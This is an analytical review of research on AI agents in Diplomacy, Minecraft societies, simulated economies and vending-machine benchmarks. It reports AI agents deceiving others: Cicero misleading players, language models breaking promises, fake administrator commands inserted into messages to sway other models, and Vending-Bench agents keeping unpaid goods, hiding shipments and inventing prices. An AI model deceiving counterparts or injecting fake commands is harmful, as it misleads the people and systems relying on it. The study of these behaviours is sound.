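Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park, Goldstein and colleagues searched the game transcripts and disagreed in *AI Deception* (2023). They define deception as regularly causing false beliefs in others to achieve some end other than the truth. They deliberately leave open whether an AI has beliefs or intentions.

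In Park and colleagues' main example, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then offered to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they could attack. The researchers call this premeditated because Cicero planned the attack with Germany before making its offer to England. In another game, Cicero attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. Cicero also told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend, when its servers had been down for ten minutes.

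Cicero's design suggests different causes for these statements. The planner gave the language model Cicero's real move for the current turn, but the moves for later turns came from a model that imitated people. A promise to defend England later may therefore have reflected what human players tend to write rather than anything the planner had chosen. The lie about a girlfriend did not involve any move, so checking the message against the plan could not have caught it. In both cases the other player ended up with a false belief, which is what matters under Park and colleagues' definition and to anyone who relies on such a system.

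Park and colleagues' examples disprove a developer's claim that Cicero would never intentionally backstab an ally, at least if planning with one player against another counts as intent. But they picked out striking cases, so their examples can't establish how often Cicero deceived people, or whether it did so more than human players deceived one another.

### Counting broken commitments

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, measured these rates in 24 new games. Each game had two to four human players, who were paid at least $70 each, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. Cicero won 20 of the games. This time the people knew that an AI was playing. They marked which of their own messages were lies and which incoming messages they thought were lies.

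The researchers also trained a program to extract promised moves from messages. It applied this rule:

`BC = 1 if a is not in A; otherwise BC = 0`

BC stands for broken commitment, a is the move a player promised, and A is the set of orders the player finally submitted. If Germany agrees to move to Sweden but does not order that move, the program counts one broken commitment, even if Germany simply changed its mind. A persuasion attempt succeeds if the other player makes a suggested move that it had not planned before the conversation.

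| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 1.5% (35 of 2,276) | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% (63 of 5,151) | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | 0.8% (53 of 6,960) | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6% (77 of 13,319) | 7.0% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people are both more deceptive and more persuasive than Cicero. The evidence on persuasion is fairly good, although people may resist advice from a player they suspect is a machine. The evidence on deception depends on whether broken commitments are counted per message or per seat. Cicero sent about 205 messages per seat in each game and people sent about 107, which lowers Cicero's rate per message. The program used to detect broken commitments found almost the same number per seat, 1.3 for Cicero and 1.4 for people.

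Only about half of the broken commitments the program flagged were real, and it missed nearly three in ten of the real ones. The comparison between people and Cicero is fair only if the program misread both equally often, which may not be the case if people write less directly. The program looked for specific moves, so it couldn't detect a false offer of alliance and might well have missed Cicero's conditional promise to defend England.

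Contrary to the program's count, players suspected more lies from Cicero (14.4% of its messages) than from other people (7.1%). They were poor judges, identifying only five of the lies that other people told them. They also lied in about 5% of their messages to Cicero, compared with 2% of their messages to people. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players thought Cicero would not hold a grudge. If so, they had some reason to, because its planner did not account for how a conversation might affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

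To find out how much talking contributed to Cicero's success, the researchers ran another 180 games with Cicero in all seven seats. Three of the copies could communicate. Depending on the game, they exchanged ordinary messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games. Using only messages about moves worked best, but it added just 0.2 supply centers compared with random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

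Cicero evidently won mainly through tactics, so its victories are limited evidence about negotiation. But the 0.2 figure applies only to copies of Cicero talking to each other. Messages could have helped more in the league, where Cicero's opponents were people who didn't know they were playing against an AI.

The two accounts of Cicero are compatible. Park and colleagues found that it could mislead people in ways its developers had tried to prevent, and Wongkamjan and colleagues found no sign that it broke promises more often than the people it played against. The second finding does not show that Cicero was an honest negotiator, because those people were playing a game famous for betrayal.

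### General-purpose models at the board

Cicero could only play Diplomacy. In June 2025, Every's *AI Diplomacy* had 18 general-purpose language models play the game, including some that people already used at work. Its creator, Alex Duffy, described OpenAI's o3 as scheming and Anthropic's Claude as often choosing peace over victory. The launch announcement on Product Hunt's *ai diplomacy* page claimed that Claude 4 Opus refused to betray anyone, even when losing.

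These were impressions from watching games. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models more systematically. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a fairly small model. Larger models generally did better, and o3 and Kimi-K2 scored highest.

For four of the models, the researchers had another language model, GPT-4o, identify promises in eight games each and judge whether the next orders fulfilled them. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%, with Qwen3 and Mistral-Small in between. Neither o3 nor any version of Claude was among the four, so these figures can't be used to confirm the contrast that attracted attention at the launch. Nor are the figures comparable with Cicero's 0.8%, which is a share of all messages, most of which contained no promise.

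Some of the difference between models could come from what they promised. All four usually kept promises to stay neutral but broke most of their promises to join an attack or support another unit. Nearly half of Kimi-K2's promises concerned attacks, compared with a quarter of Gemini's. The transport formula can correct for this by applying each model's rates to Gemini's mix of promises:

| Model | Promises broken, own mix | Promises broken, Gemini's mix |
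|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34% | 34% |
| Qwen3 | 44% | 45% |
| Mistral-Small | 46% | 48% |
| Kimi-K2 | 51% | 48% |

Gemini still has the lowest rate, and it was lowest for each type of promise separately. The other three models become almost indistinguishable. Each model played only eight games, all as France, so the data can support little more than this one consistent difference.

It is also unclear how many of these broken promises were betrayals. Duffy and colleagues think the models may have understood which promises would most limit their freedom. But the models often wrote invalid orders, especially support orders, which are complicated. A model that promises support and then gets the order wrong looks the same as one that lied. The judge's verdicts agreed 84% of the time across three settings of GPT-4o, but this doesn't settle the question, because a single model could make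 the same mistake every time.

#### The effect of instructions

Duffy and colleagues wrote three increasingly aggressive sets of instructions, the last of which told models that their units were "conquistadors, not castle guards". Mistral-Small went from leaving its units in place 59% of the time to 24%. Devstral-Small, playing France, went from winning 3 games out of 10 to winning 9. These results concern aggression and victory rather than broken promises, but a model told to conquer would probably keep its word at a different rate than before. A rate of broken promises therefore describes how a model behaves under a particular set of instructions.

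In another experiment, the researchers told a model playing Turkey to win over six hostile neighbors, all controlled by Mistral-Small, and told it which method of persuasion to use. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. The most effective method was inserting a fake administrator command into a message, which improved a neighbor's attitude in 31% of attempts, compared with 11% for lies. The researchers ordered the lies, so the experiment measured how well lying works on Mistral-Small, but not how often a model would choose to lie.

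Additional training can also change how models negotiate. Li and colleagues had three models reply to messages from real games. The models used a different mix of tactics from people, offering less reassurance, for example. Training them on 18,420 messages from turns in which human players had gained ground made their style more like people's. The researchers did not test whether the training helped the models win more games.

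*Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) used the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, for all seven players in a version of Diplomacy set in ancient China. Each copy received a different persona based on historical texts. If one state in such a game betrays its neighbors more than the others do, the difference must come from its persona, its starting position or luck, because all the players share the same model.

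### Punishing agents that break agreements

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, studied simpler agents that exchanged formal contracts instead of sentences. A contract might commit two players to peace for a turn or specify every move they would make. When contracts were binding, agents that could make them won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that couldn't. By contrast, Cicero gained 0.2 supply centers from its messages. The difference suggests that communication helps more when players can rely on it.

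The researchers then allowed agents to break contracts. Some agents, called deviators, calculated their best move assuming the other side would keep its promise. Deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always honored their agreements.

Refusing any further contracts with a deviator reduced its advantage. Active punishment worked better. A punishing agent chose the move that maximized this quantity:

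`Vi − αVj`

The agent picks the move with the highest Vi − αVj, where Vi is its own chance of winning, Vj is the deviator's, and α is the importance of hurting the deviator, which the researchers set to 1. Suppose one move gives the agent a 20% chance of winning and the deviator 15%, while another gives them 17% and 5%. The first scores 5 and the second 12, so the agent chooses the second, giving up 3 percentage points of its own chance to take 10 from the deviator's. When most players behaved this way, deviators won less often than punishers.

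Kramár and colleagues next tuned a deviator to do as well as possible against six punishers. It learned to wait until it had a lot to gain and the others were too weak to retaliate, and it kept more than 99.7% of its contracts. In games where it broke a contract, it first did so around turn 82 of 101 under one set of negotiating rules and turn 93 of 110 under the other. It won slightly more than half of those games, but overall it won only 1% to 2% more often than the punishers.

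The tuned agent deviated by the same method as the earlier deviators, but it waited longer to start because the other players would punish it. This is the clearest evidence that the rate of broken promises depends on the surroundings. Punishment isn't a complete solution, though, because it also harms the punishers, who would be tempted to leave it to others. Kramár and colleagues suggest that repeated games, reputations or something like a court might be needed to keep agents honest.

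### From the board to the market

Most trade already has these things. A buyer and a seller can both gain from a deal, whereas a supply center that France wins is one that somebody else can't have. Traders also expect to meet again. Suppose a supplier earns $100 a month from a customer who stays each month with a probability of 90%, but leaves at once if cheated. The value of keeping the customer is:

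`δv / (1 − δ) = 0.9 × $100 / 0.1 = $900`

Here v is the monthly profit and δ is the probability that the relationship continues. Cheating pays only if it brings in more than $900. If both sides know this is the last order, δ is zero and any gain makes cheating worthwhile, unless the threat of a court case or a bad review deters it. Diplomacy resembles that last order because the alliance has to end before anyone can win.

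Some commerce resembles Diplomacy more closely. Rival bidders for a single contract can't all win, tourists rarely return to the same taxi driver, and a failing firm has little future business to protect. An agent's behavior in the game could be more informative about those cases, though the law still forbids much of what Diplomacy allows.

The norm against lying is also weaker in Diplomacy than in real economies. Players accept that others may lie, so the moral term in Levitt and List's model has little effect on their choices. Few people would refuse to hire someone for betraying an ally in the game. Language models learn from human writing, in which betrayal is a normal part of Diplomacy, so they may also treat lying in the game as a special case.

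Researchers can remove some of these differences. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), models exchange one short, non-binding message before each decision, and the number of rounds isn't announced in advance. The stabilizing effect reported in the title is more encouraging for trade than the broken promises in Diplomacy. But the agents were told to care only about points and could not leave, which is the main thing a cheated customer can do. A commercial theme doesn't solve the problem either. *TradeWar* (2026), a test in which language models negotiate over trade, describes its scope as "bounded" and "non-predictive".

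How well a finding from Diplomacy carries over to real economies depends on whether it concerns a capability, which is something an agent can do in at least some circumstances, or a propensity, which is how often the agent does it in particular circumstances. One clear example establishes a capability, and it remains valid evidence when the rules change. General-purpose models can break their promises, and they can mislead another model when told to. A company should assume that a model with these abilities still has them when it negotiates a purchase. Cicero's skills are a partial exception, because its planner was limited to Diplomacy and could not have bargained over a price.

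Propensities don't carry over in this way. Kimi-K2's 51% depends on the model, its instructions, six weak opponents, a game with one winner and a judge that may have counted clumsy orders as betrayals. Changing any of these could change the figure, and even the order of the models might change. Reweighting can't correct for a difference in rules. The direction of Kramár and colleagues' result is more likely to hold, since agents that try to maximize their gains should break fewer agreements wherever they reliably lose more than they gain by breaking them.

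Good behavior in Diplomacy might be more informative than bad. If Claude 4 Opus did keep its promises while losing a game that permits lying, it passed a harder test than most suppliers face. But a model could also stay loyal because it failed to notice a profitable betrayal, or because it recognized that it was being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Duffy and colleagues' system gives each player a private diary. An entry that worked out a winning betrayal and then rejected it would show that the model had noticed the opportunity, but it would not rule out evaluation awareness.

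## AI societies in Minecraft and online worlds

In Diplomacy, seven players can do little except talk and move units. Some researchers have instead put dozens or hundreds of AI agents into worlds where they can gather materials, make things, choose occupations and vote on rules. Their reports describe agents that became farmers, paid taxes and spread a religion. How useful these reports are as evidence about societies depends on what the designers wrote into the agents' instructions and on how many independent cases a crowd of near-identical agents provides.

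### Project Sid

In 2024 the company Altera ran such experiments in Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and turn them into tools, food and buildings. *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes each agent as ten modules running at once, many of them prompts to a language model. One stored memories, one kept track of what other agents seemed to want, and one handled conversation. A central module made the main decisions and passed them to the rest. Without it, an agent might answer "Sure thing!" to a neighbor's request for a pickaxe, then walk off to explore instead.

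These agents now look primitive as players. Working alone, they collected an average of 17 of the game's roughly 1,000 kinds of item in half an hour. *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* (Dent, 2026) reported that in October 2026 four agents running Google's Gemini 4 killed the Ender Dragon, the monster that players have to beat to finish the game, without human help. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* reported that the agents died 605 times and wrote 2,783 programs in the process. Project Sid's claims, however, are about how agents behave in groups rather than how well they play.

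### Thirty villagers and their jobs

In the first group experiment, 30 agents spent 20 minutes in a village. They all had the same personality and the same goal of surviving and creating an efficient village. Every five to ten seconds, each agent set itself a smaller goal, such as gathering oak planks for a shelter. Another language model then inferred each agent's role from these smaller goals, five at a time. The agents became farmers, miners, engineers, guards, explorers and blacksmiths, and most kept their roles.

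The researchers measured the variety of roles by their entropy, which one can write like this:

`H = −Σ p log2(p)`

Here p is the share of agents in a role, and the sum runs over all roles. H is 0 if all 30 agents farm and about 2.6 if they split evenly among six roles. When the researchers removed the module that let agents form impressions of one another, the agents chose similar roles and kept switching between them.

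This is reasonable evidence that information about others caused the agents to divide up the work, since the researchers changed the module and repeated the runs. The variety of roles is more interesting than their persistence, because the prompt included an instruction for agents to keep their current goal unless they had already accomplished it, but no instruction to do something different from their neighbors.

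Some of the variety in roles may come from the labels. In the paper's example, the agent labeled "engineer" had set itself the same goal five times, to build an automated farm, and Ahn and colleagues admit that "farmer" would also have been correct. The agents' actions did fit their roles, with farmers gathering seeds and guards making fences. But people specialize because they can trade. A baker can bake all day only if somebody else grows the wheat and will sell it. The paper tracks what the villagers intended and did, but not whether they depended on one another's work, so their roles may not have amounted to a division of labor.

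The designers also influenced which jobs appeared by changing the shared goal. Some agents became scouts and strategists when the goal was to create a military society, and curators and collectors when it was to create an artistic village.

### Taxes without a tax inspector

In the second experiment, a constitution required 25 agents to put 20% of their belongings into community chests. Every two minutes they received a signal and had 20 seconds to deposit this tax. Three other agents campaigned for either higher or lower taxes. Five minutes in, the agents commented on the constitution, an AI election manager turned the comments into amendments, and the 25 taxpayers voted on them. The amended constitution took effect after ten minutes, halfway through the run.

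Before the vote, the agents paid about 20% in tax, whichever side was campaigning. In one run with anti-tax campaigners, the vote cut the rate to between 5% and 10%, and payments fell to 9%. Across four runs of each condition, average payments fell after the vote when the campaigners opposed tax and rose when they supported it. In other runs, the researchers kept the constitution unchanged whatever the agents wanted, and payments stayed the same.

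The agents under the unchanged constitution are a good control. They heard the same campaigners and kept paying 20%, so the campaigners must have affected payments by changing the law rather than by persuading agents to disobey it.

The designers supplied much of the rest, including the tax, the voting procedure, the signal to pay and the campaigners' opinions. They instructed one anti-tax campaigner that the rate "should be around 5-10%", the range the voters adopted.

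The least lifelike result is that the agents paid almost all the tax they owed. The researchers left out police because agents that enforced the law would have been too complicated to build, although one guard began watching the chests. When nobody enforces a tax, people often pay less than they owe. Employees can hide very little of a salary that their employer reports to the tax office, but people paid in cash commonly leave some of their income out. A villager with a private inventory and no inspector is more like the person paid in cash. If the new law let each villager choose a rate between 5% and 10%, a selfish villager would have paid 5%, but the average was 9%.

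The agents probably paid the tax because the law was in their prompts, and developers train language models to follow their prompts. Paying may also have made little difference to them, since an agent that gave up ten planks would seldom need them before the 20 minutes were over. A stricter test would give each agent a use for every plank and let it learn about the tax only from other villagers.

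The result is more useful as evidence about AI agents than about taxpayers. It suggests that an agent can follow a rule in its instructions even when nobody enforces it, at least when the agent has little to gain by breaking it.

### A religion that could only grow

The largest experiment that Ahn and colleagues analyzed was a single two-and-a-half-hour run with 500 agents. About 200 lived in six towns and the rest in the countryside. Most had randomly generated personalities, but 20 were priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion. The priests were told that they "cannot help but continue to invite others".

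An agent counted as a direct convert once it had said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert if it had said only "pasta" or "spaghetti". The number of converts was still rising after two hours, but it could not have fallen, because agents could never move down this scale. An agent that used one of these words while rejecting the religion would also have counted as a convert. The run shows that a phrase can spread from town to town through conversation. Evidence of belief would have to come from actions that require effort or goods, such as giving food to the priests.

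Towns also differed in what their agents talked about. Environmental projects were popular in Woodhaven and pranks in Clearwater, which the researchers interpret as separate cultural trends. But Woodhaven's name and forest surroundings could have suggested the topic. Running the same world ten times could have shown whether environmental projects always became popular there or whether a few chance conversations made the difference.

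### Why 500 agents can count as two

A sample of 500 AI agents is less informative than its size suggests, even though 500 participants would be a large sample in most experiments on people. Agents that run on the same language model are much more alike than 500 people would be, and agents in the same world also influence one another.

Suppose a researcher averages some measurement over n agents, such as the share of their goods they pay in tax. If the agents are independent and each measurement has variance σ², the average has variance σ²/n, so more agents make it more precise. If every pair of agents has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is instead:

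`σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n`

The effective sample size is the number of independent agents that would give an average of the same precision:

`n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)`

With 500 agents and a correlation ρ of 0.5, the effective sample size is 500 / (1 + 499 × 0.5) = 500 / 250.5, or about 2. Adding agents hardly helps, because the effective size can never exceed 1/ρ.

| Agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
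|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 20 | 7.4 | 1.9 |
| 500 | 500 | 83 | 9.8 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 99 | 10 | 2.0 |

Ahn and colleagues report no such correlation, so 0.5 is only an illustration. The right value also depends on what the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. If the conclusion is about people, or about language models in general, the shared model matters a great deal because any quirk it has will push all 500 agents in the same direction. If it is only about agents running that one model, the quirk is part of what the researcher wants to measure, but the shared world is still a problem because one persuasive priest can affect everybody.

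Giving agents different personalities should lower the correlation, but by an unknown amount. Researchers still build populations this way. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), for example, every agent in a small economy uses the same unchanging model, and only their prompts differ.

Researchers can avoid the problem by treating each world, rather than each agent, as one observation. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, ran 24 separate worlds of six agents each, half of them with GPT models and half with DeepSeek. Each agent began with 38 units of energy, used 3 a day plus a small amount for every call to its model, and dropped out when it had none left. Agents could create new energy only by solving cybersecurity puzzles, and only three new puzzles appeared each day.

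In six of the 12 main worlds, agents elected a leader who decided who got the puzzles. In the other six, they held the same elections, but the program handed out the puzzles at random. Inequality in work and energy, measured on an index from 0 to 1, was 0.085 higher where the leader had real power. The 72 agents called their models 18,349 times, and treating each call as a separate case would have made almost any difference look certain. With each world treated as one case, the p-value was 0.025, which only just met the threshold that Zhang and Shang had set in advance. The result covers only two families of models, and the effect was more than twice as large with GPT as with DeepSeek.

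Zhang and Shang also ran four worlds in which agents could still see and transfer energy, but running out had no consequences. Agents made only 1 transfer in these worlds, compared with 41 in four matching worlds where energy mattered. Something was at stake for these agents only if the program made it affect what they could do next. However, the evidence is weaker than the totals suggest, because GPT agents accounted for 39 of the drop of 40 transfers. The DeepSeek agents had hardly helped one another even when energy mattered.

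### What the models have read

The text used to train language models describes nearly every kind of society. An agent may therefore become a blacksmith because villages in books have blacksmiths, whether or not anyone in its own village needs iron. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that their agents cannot show how democracy or money first arose, but the same problem applies to familiar behavior such as paying taxes, which is also in the training text. Similar results can have different causes, as with the wealth curves of Pardus and Sweden. An agent society may resemble a human one simply because the model is repeating descriptions of human societies.

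Human players also bring knowledge into games. The Team Fortress 2 traders, for example, already had experience with money. But they were using their own time and property, so they had a reason to abandon a custom that didn't work.

To test for recall, researchers could build a world where the familiar behavior fails, such as a Minecraft village where crops never grow and all the food comes from fishing. Agents that respond to their circumstances should give up farming after a failed harvest or two, while agents relying on recalled stories about villages would keep farming.

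In a milder test of this kind, Zhang and Shang replaced the political words in the agents' instructions with neutral symbols and left the rules unchanged. Agents competed for the leader's position at least as often as before, so the word "election" was not what prompted them to compete. Loans and promises of work became rarer, but with only four worlds, that could be chance. A model may also recognize an election from its rules, even when the political words are removed.

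Recall of training data matters much less to a researcher studying AI agents themselves. If a model pays its taxes in Minecraft because it read about taxpayers in training, it will have that same training in any other job. Recall becomes a problem when researchers use the agents as stand-ins for people.

### Agents that learned from nothing

An earlier approach used agents that had read nothing at all. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, relied on reinforcement learning, in which a program starts with more or less random actions and gradually favors those that earn it more reward. Four or ten agents collected wood and stone, traded them, and built houses for coins. Each agent's reward came from changes in this quantity:

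`u = (C^(1 − η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L`

C is the number of coins the agent has, and L is the total effort it has spent. η determines how quickly extra coins lose their value. If η is 0.5, the first 100 coins add 20 to u and the next 100 add only about 8, so eventually more work isn't worth the effort.

These agents specialized too, because the program paid some of them more per house than others. In *The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier version of the work, the pay ranged from 11.3 to 22.2 coins per house. The lowest-paid agents stopped building and sold materials to the highest-paid agent, because both sides earned more that way.

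They also learned to avoid tax. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins earned in a year and 10% on anything above that. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 50 + 50 = 100. If it earns 200 in one year and nothing in the next, it pays 50 + 10 = 60. High-earning agents learned to bunch their income in this way when top rates were low, but Zheng and colleagues did not see this under a US-style schedule, where rates rise with income. The villagers in Project Sid, which had learned about taxes from text, paid in full, while the agents with no prior information about tax found a legal way to pay less. This is probably because the villagers had learned to follow text, while the other agents had learned to collect reward.

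A second AI system set the tax rates, aiming to balance equality and total output. In the 2020 paper, the researchers tested one of its tax schedules on people recruited online and paid about $20 an hour. Although the game was built for the purpose, they had to make substantial changes for human players. They removed trading because no version of it was easy enough to use, and they divided the income brackets by three because people produced less than the AI agents. People also blocked each other's way to resources and trapped one another in corners, which the AI agents had not learned to do.

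Among people, the schedule balanced equality and output about as well as a leading formula from economic theory, much as it had among AI agents, and better than no tax. It did better than every alternative on a measure that gave more weight to the poor. This is an encouraging case of a result carrying over from AI agents to people, but the researchers dropped 14 of 125 rounds because total output was very low. They had reason to suspect bad connections, but taxes can also reduce output, so dropping those rounds may have removed some of the effect they wanted to measure. They did not recommend the schedule for any real economy.

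Most newer simulations use language models. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026), an overview of this research, points out that the underlying model stays fixed, so these agents, unlike older ones, gain no lasting new skills or tools during a simulation. The 2,783 programs from the Minecraft run suggest that this limit is already weakening.

### Simulated players of a real MMO

A game operator could test a rule on artificial players before imposing it on real ones. The agents would have to behave like that game's players, which a company can check against its server logs. *Empowering Economic Simulation for Massively Multiplayer Online Games through Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) starts with a week of logs from 16,294 players of an MMO published by NetEase, the Chinese company where many of the team work.

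The researchers sorted the players into five groups by features such as hours online, money spent and equipment owned. GPT-4 then wrote a short description of each group. A "Spending Enthusiast", for instance, spends both time and money, while a "Casual Gamer" spends little of either. Each simulated player was a language model with one of these descriptions in its prompt. It could collect materials, improve its character, buy tokens with real currency, bid in an auction, or bargain with another agent in private messages.

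To find out whether the agents behaved like people, the researchers split the agents' decisions into sequences of 15 and had GPT-4 rate from 1 to 5 how well each sequence matched the agent's description. The average ratings were between 3.75 and 3.89. Three people rated a fifth of the sequences and agreed with GPT-4 95% of the time. These ratings show that the agents followed their descriptions fairly well, but they are weak evidence that the agents acted like the 16,294 players, because the raters compared the agents with a paragraph about those players, not with what the players did.

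The agents also earned more in the game than earlier reinforcement-learning agents, scoring 121 against 92 in the world with the most resources. Xu and colleagues reasonably treat this as evidence that the agents understand the game. But many real players are bad at the game or don't care about their score, so an agent that plays better can be a less accurate model of them.

In a market of 30 agents, the auction price tended to be higher when buyers outnumbered sellers, with a correlation of 0.67. The researchers conclude that the simulation reproduces real economic principles. Like the potion experiment in Arden, this is an easy test, because the agents could see how many buyers and sellers there were, and language models are trained on text about prices rising when goods are scarce. The paper doesn't compare the simulated prices with prices in the real game, which would have been a much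 harder test.

NetEase could run that test with data it already collects. It could build the agents from one month of logs and use them to predict prices in the next month, preferably one in which the company changed a rule. If the agents got the direction and rough size of the price change right, an operator would have some reason to use them before changing another rule.

### An offline copy of EVE Online

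Google DeepMind's EVE Online project is a partnership with the game's operator, Fenris Creations. The company, then called CCP Games, bought its independence from its Korean owner for $120 million in 2026 and took its current name. Google then acquired a minority stake (Tom's Hardware, *Google's DeepMind to train AI on player actions in quarter-million-player MMORPG*).

*From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, August 2026) sets out the order of DeepMind's research. It begins with an offline copy of EVE Online, separate from live players, then moves to EVE Frontier, a newer game with programmable structures, where people and agents would share a world. DeepMind would consider bringing agents into the live EVE Online only once their abilities are mature. It wants to study memory, long-range planning, and how agents can learn new skills without forgetting earlier ones.

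Working offline makes sense as a precaution, because EVE is famous for players who succeed through scams, and an agent that learned to scam could ruin real people's work. It would also let DeepMind run the parallel-server experiments that Castronova and Falk proposed.

A copy of EVE can preserve the map, the ships and the recipe for a hull, but not the 200,000 to 300,000 monthly players whose differing wants set its prices. Suppose tritanium costs 4 ISK in one region and 5 in another. In the live game, some haulers notice while others are asleep, and a few of those who notice are afraid of pirates, so the gap closes gradually. In a copy populated by a hundred versions of one agent, all of them might notice at once, buy up the supply and collapse the price in the other region by arriving together to sell. This crash would be evidence about agents that think alike, not about EVE. It may still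 be useful to have that evidence before such agents trade in real markets.

An offline copy also removes the stakes, because nobody in it spent weeks earning the ship that an agent destroys, and nobody will hold a grudge about it next year. DeepMind could fill the copy with programs that imitate recorded players. These programs might react realistically to situations in the records, but if an agent invented a new kind of fraud, the records would contain nothing like it, and the programs could not learn from it as people would.

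EVE Frontier should therefore be the more informative stage for studying trust and trade. It would still have a selection problem, since people who choose to play alongside AI agents may be unusually tolerant of them. DeepMind could reduce this problem by randomly assigning players to regions with many or few agents and comparing what they trade and how long they stay.

### Games only for agents

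SpaceMolt is a text-based space MMO with no human players. Its AI agents mine, trade, form factions and fight, taking one action every ten seconds. Its makers also used AI to write most of the code, as PC Gamer reported in *This space MMO was coded by AI, is played by AI*. Only a handful of agents were playing when Ars Technica covered the launch in *No humans allowed* (February 2026).

Such a game has one clear advantage over Project Sid. Its agents should be less alike, because many different people connect them and can use different models and instructions. It also has weaknesses that a laboratory could avoid. People may coach their agents, so an observer who sees a clever trade can't easily tell who thought of it. The game's credits have no value outside it, unlike the money in shops that AI agents run for paying customers. SpaceMolt's makers ask whether agents will form stable economies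 or "descend into chaos", but there is no answer yet.

Moltbook, which opened shortly before SpaceMolt, is a social network for AI agents rather than a game, but it gives some idea of how a large, mixed population of agents behaves. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) reports that Moltbook attracted more than 175,000 agents and 2.19 million posts within weeks. Transactions in digital tokens made up 62.8% of the posts. The agents that posted them were largely separate from those that held conversations, with only 3.6% of agents doing both.

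A researcher who read a sample of the conversations would have described a talkative community and missed most of the activity. The counts are less useful for explaining what caused that activity, because the agents' owners had given them different objectives, and one owner who wants tokens can set up a thousand agents to collect them. Until researchers know how many owners there were, they can't say how many independent decisions produced the 62.8%.

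## AI agents in simulated and real shops

No one loses real money when an agent goes bankrupt in SpaceMolt, and there is no real space economy to compare the game with. Small shops allow a more direct test of whether agents behave the same way in simulated and real businesses. Since 2025, companies have given AI agents much the same shopkeeping job in simulations and in offices with real stock, money and customers. The comparison is imperfect because the models usually differed between the two settings and many of the customers worked for AI companies.

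### A simulated vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) describe a test built by their AI safety evaluation company, Andon Labs. A language model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It looks for wholesalers with a search engine, orders by email, sets prices, and instructs a second agent to fill the machine and collect the cash. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, meaning its cash plus its unsold stock at wholesale prices.

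Another language model, GPT-4o, writes the wholesalers' replies, using facts about real companies. It also gives each product a reference price, a normal level of daily sales and a price elasticity. In simplified form, the program then calculates sales like this:

`sales = b × (1 + ε × (p − r) / r)`

Here b is normal sales, ε is the elasticity, p is the agent's price and r is the reference price. Suppose a soda normally sells 10 cans a day at $2 and has an elasticity of −1.5. If the agent charges $2.40, or 20% more, sales fall by 30% to 7 cans. If each can costs $1 wholesale, daily profit falls from $10 to $9.80. The program also adjusts sales for the weekday, season, weather and variety of products, and adds random noise.

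These customers only buy or don't buy. Nobody complains about the price, asks for a discount or claims to be the agent's boss.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average of $2,218 over five runs. One person who tried the task for five hours finished with $844. But Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run. It tried to stock products before they had arrived, concluded that the business had failed, and wrote to the FBI to report the $2 daily fee as a cybercrime. Several other models also assumed that products had arrived because they were due, and rarely recovered.

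Backlund and Petersson also removed the daily fee in some runs with a smaller model, GPT-4o mini. Sales didn't rise, and the agent often just waited for the next day. The agent seems to have worked harder when it had to pay the fee, but five runs with such variable results are too few to be sure.

### Higher scores and worse conduct

The current version adds several difficulties, including suppliers who try to cheat, deliveries that fail and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Each run simulates a year and is scored only on the final money balance. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was first on the leaderboard of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, with an average of $15,515.

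In the Arena, a competitive version of Vending-Bench, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports how three newer models did in six solo runs and four Arena games.

| Model | Average alone | Average in the Arena | Treatment of suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | Kept goods it had not paid for |
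| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | Hid duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | Made up past prices and misstated agreed terms |

None of the three colluded on prices, but all of them deceived suppliers. A final balance doesn't distinguish skill from theft. *AutoVend* (2026) introduces a similar test and makes the related point that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeded.

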